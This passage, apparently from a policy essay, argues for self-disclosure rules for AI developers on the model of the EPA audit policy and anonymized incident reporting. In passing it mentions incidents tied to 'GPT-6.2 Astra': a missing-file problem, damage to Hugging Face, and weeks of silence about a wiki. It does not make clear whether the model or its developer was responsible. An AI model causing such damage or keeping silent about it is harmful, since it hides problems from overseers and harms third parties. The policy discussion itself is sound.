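A narrower rule could protect reporting but leave the company liable for the harm. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it finds its own violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it. It may still have to give up any money it saved by breaking the law, and the policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance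 and environmental performance. These companies volunteered, so they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

For AI, a similar rule could remove extra penalties when a developer reports a bad result promptly and fixes the flaw by a set date. It would have covered the missing-file problem in GPT-6.2 Astra, if the fix reached customers outside Codex, but not the damage to Hugging Face or the weeks of silence about the wiki.

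Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and remove their names, so that governments can learn about problems without punishing whoever found them. This resembles pilots' confidential reporting, and it would suit near misses that nobody outside the company has noticed. Like the economists, they warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments if they must report only the ones they choose to run. Protecting disclosed results doesn't remove that reason entirely, because a bad result can still delay a launch, as it did for GPT-6.1 Astra.
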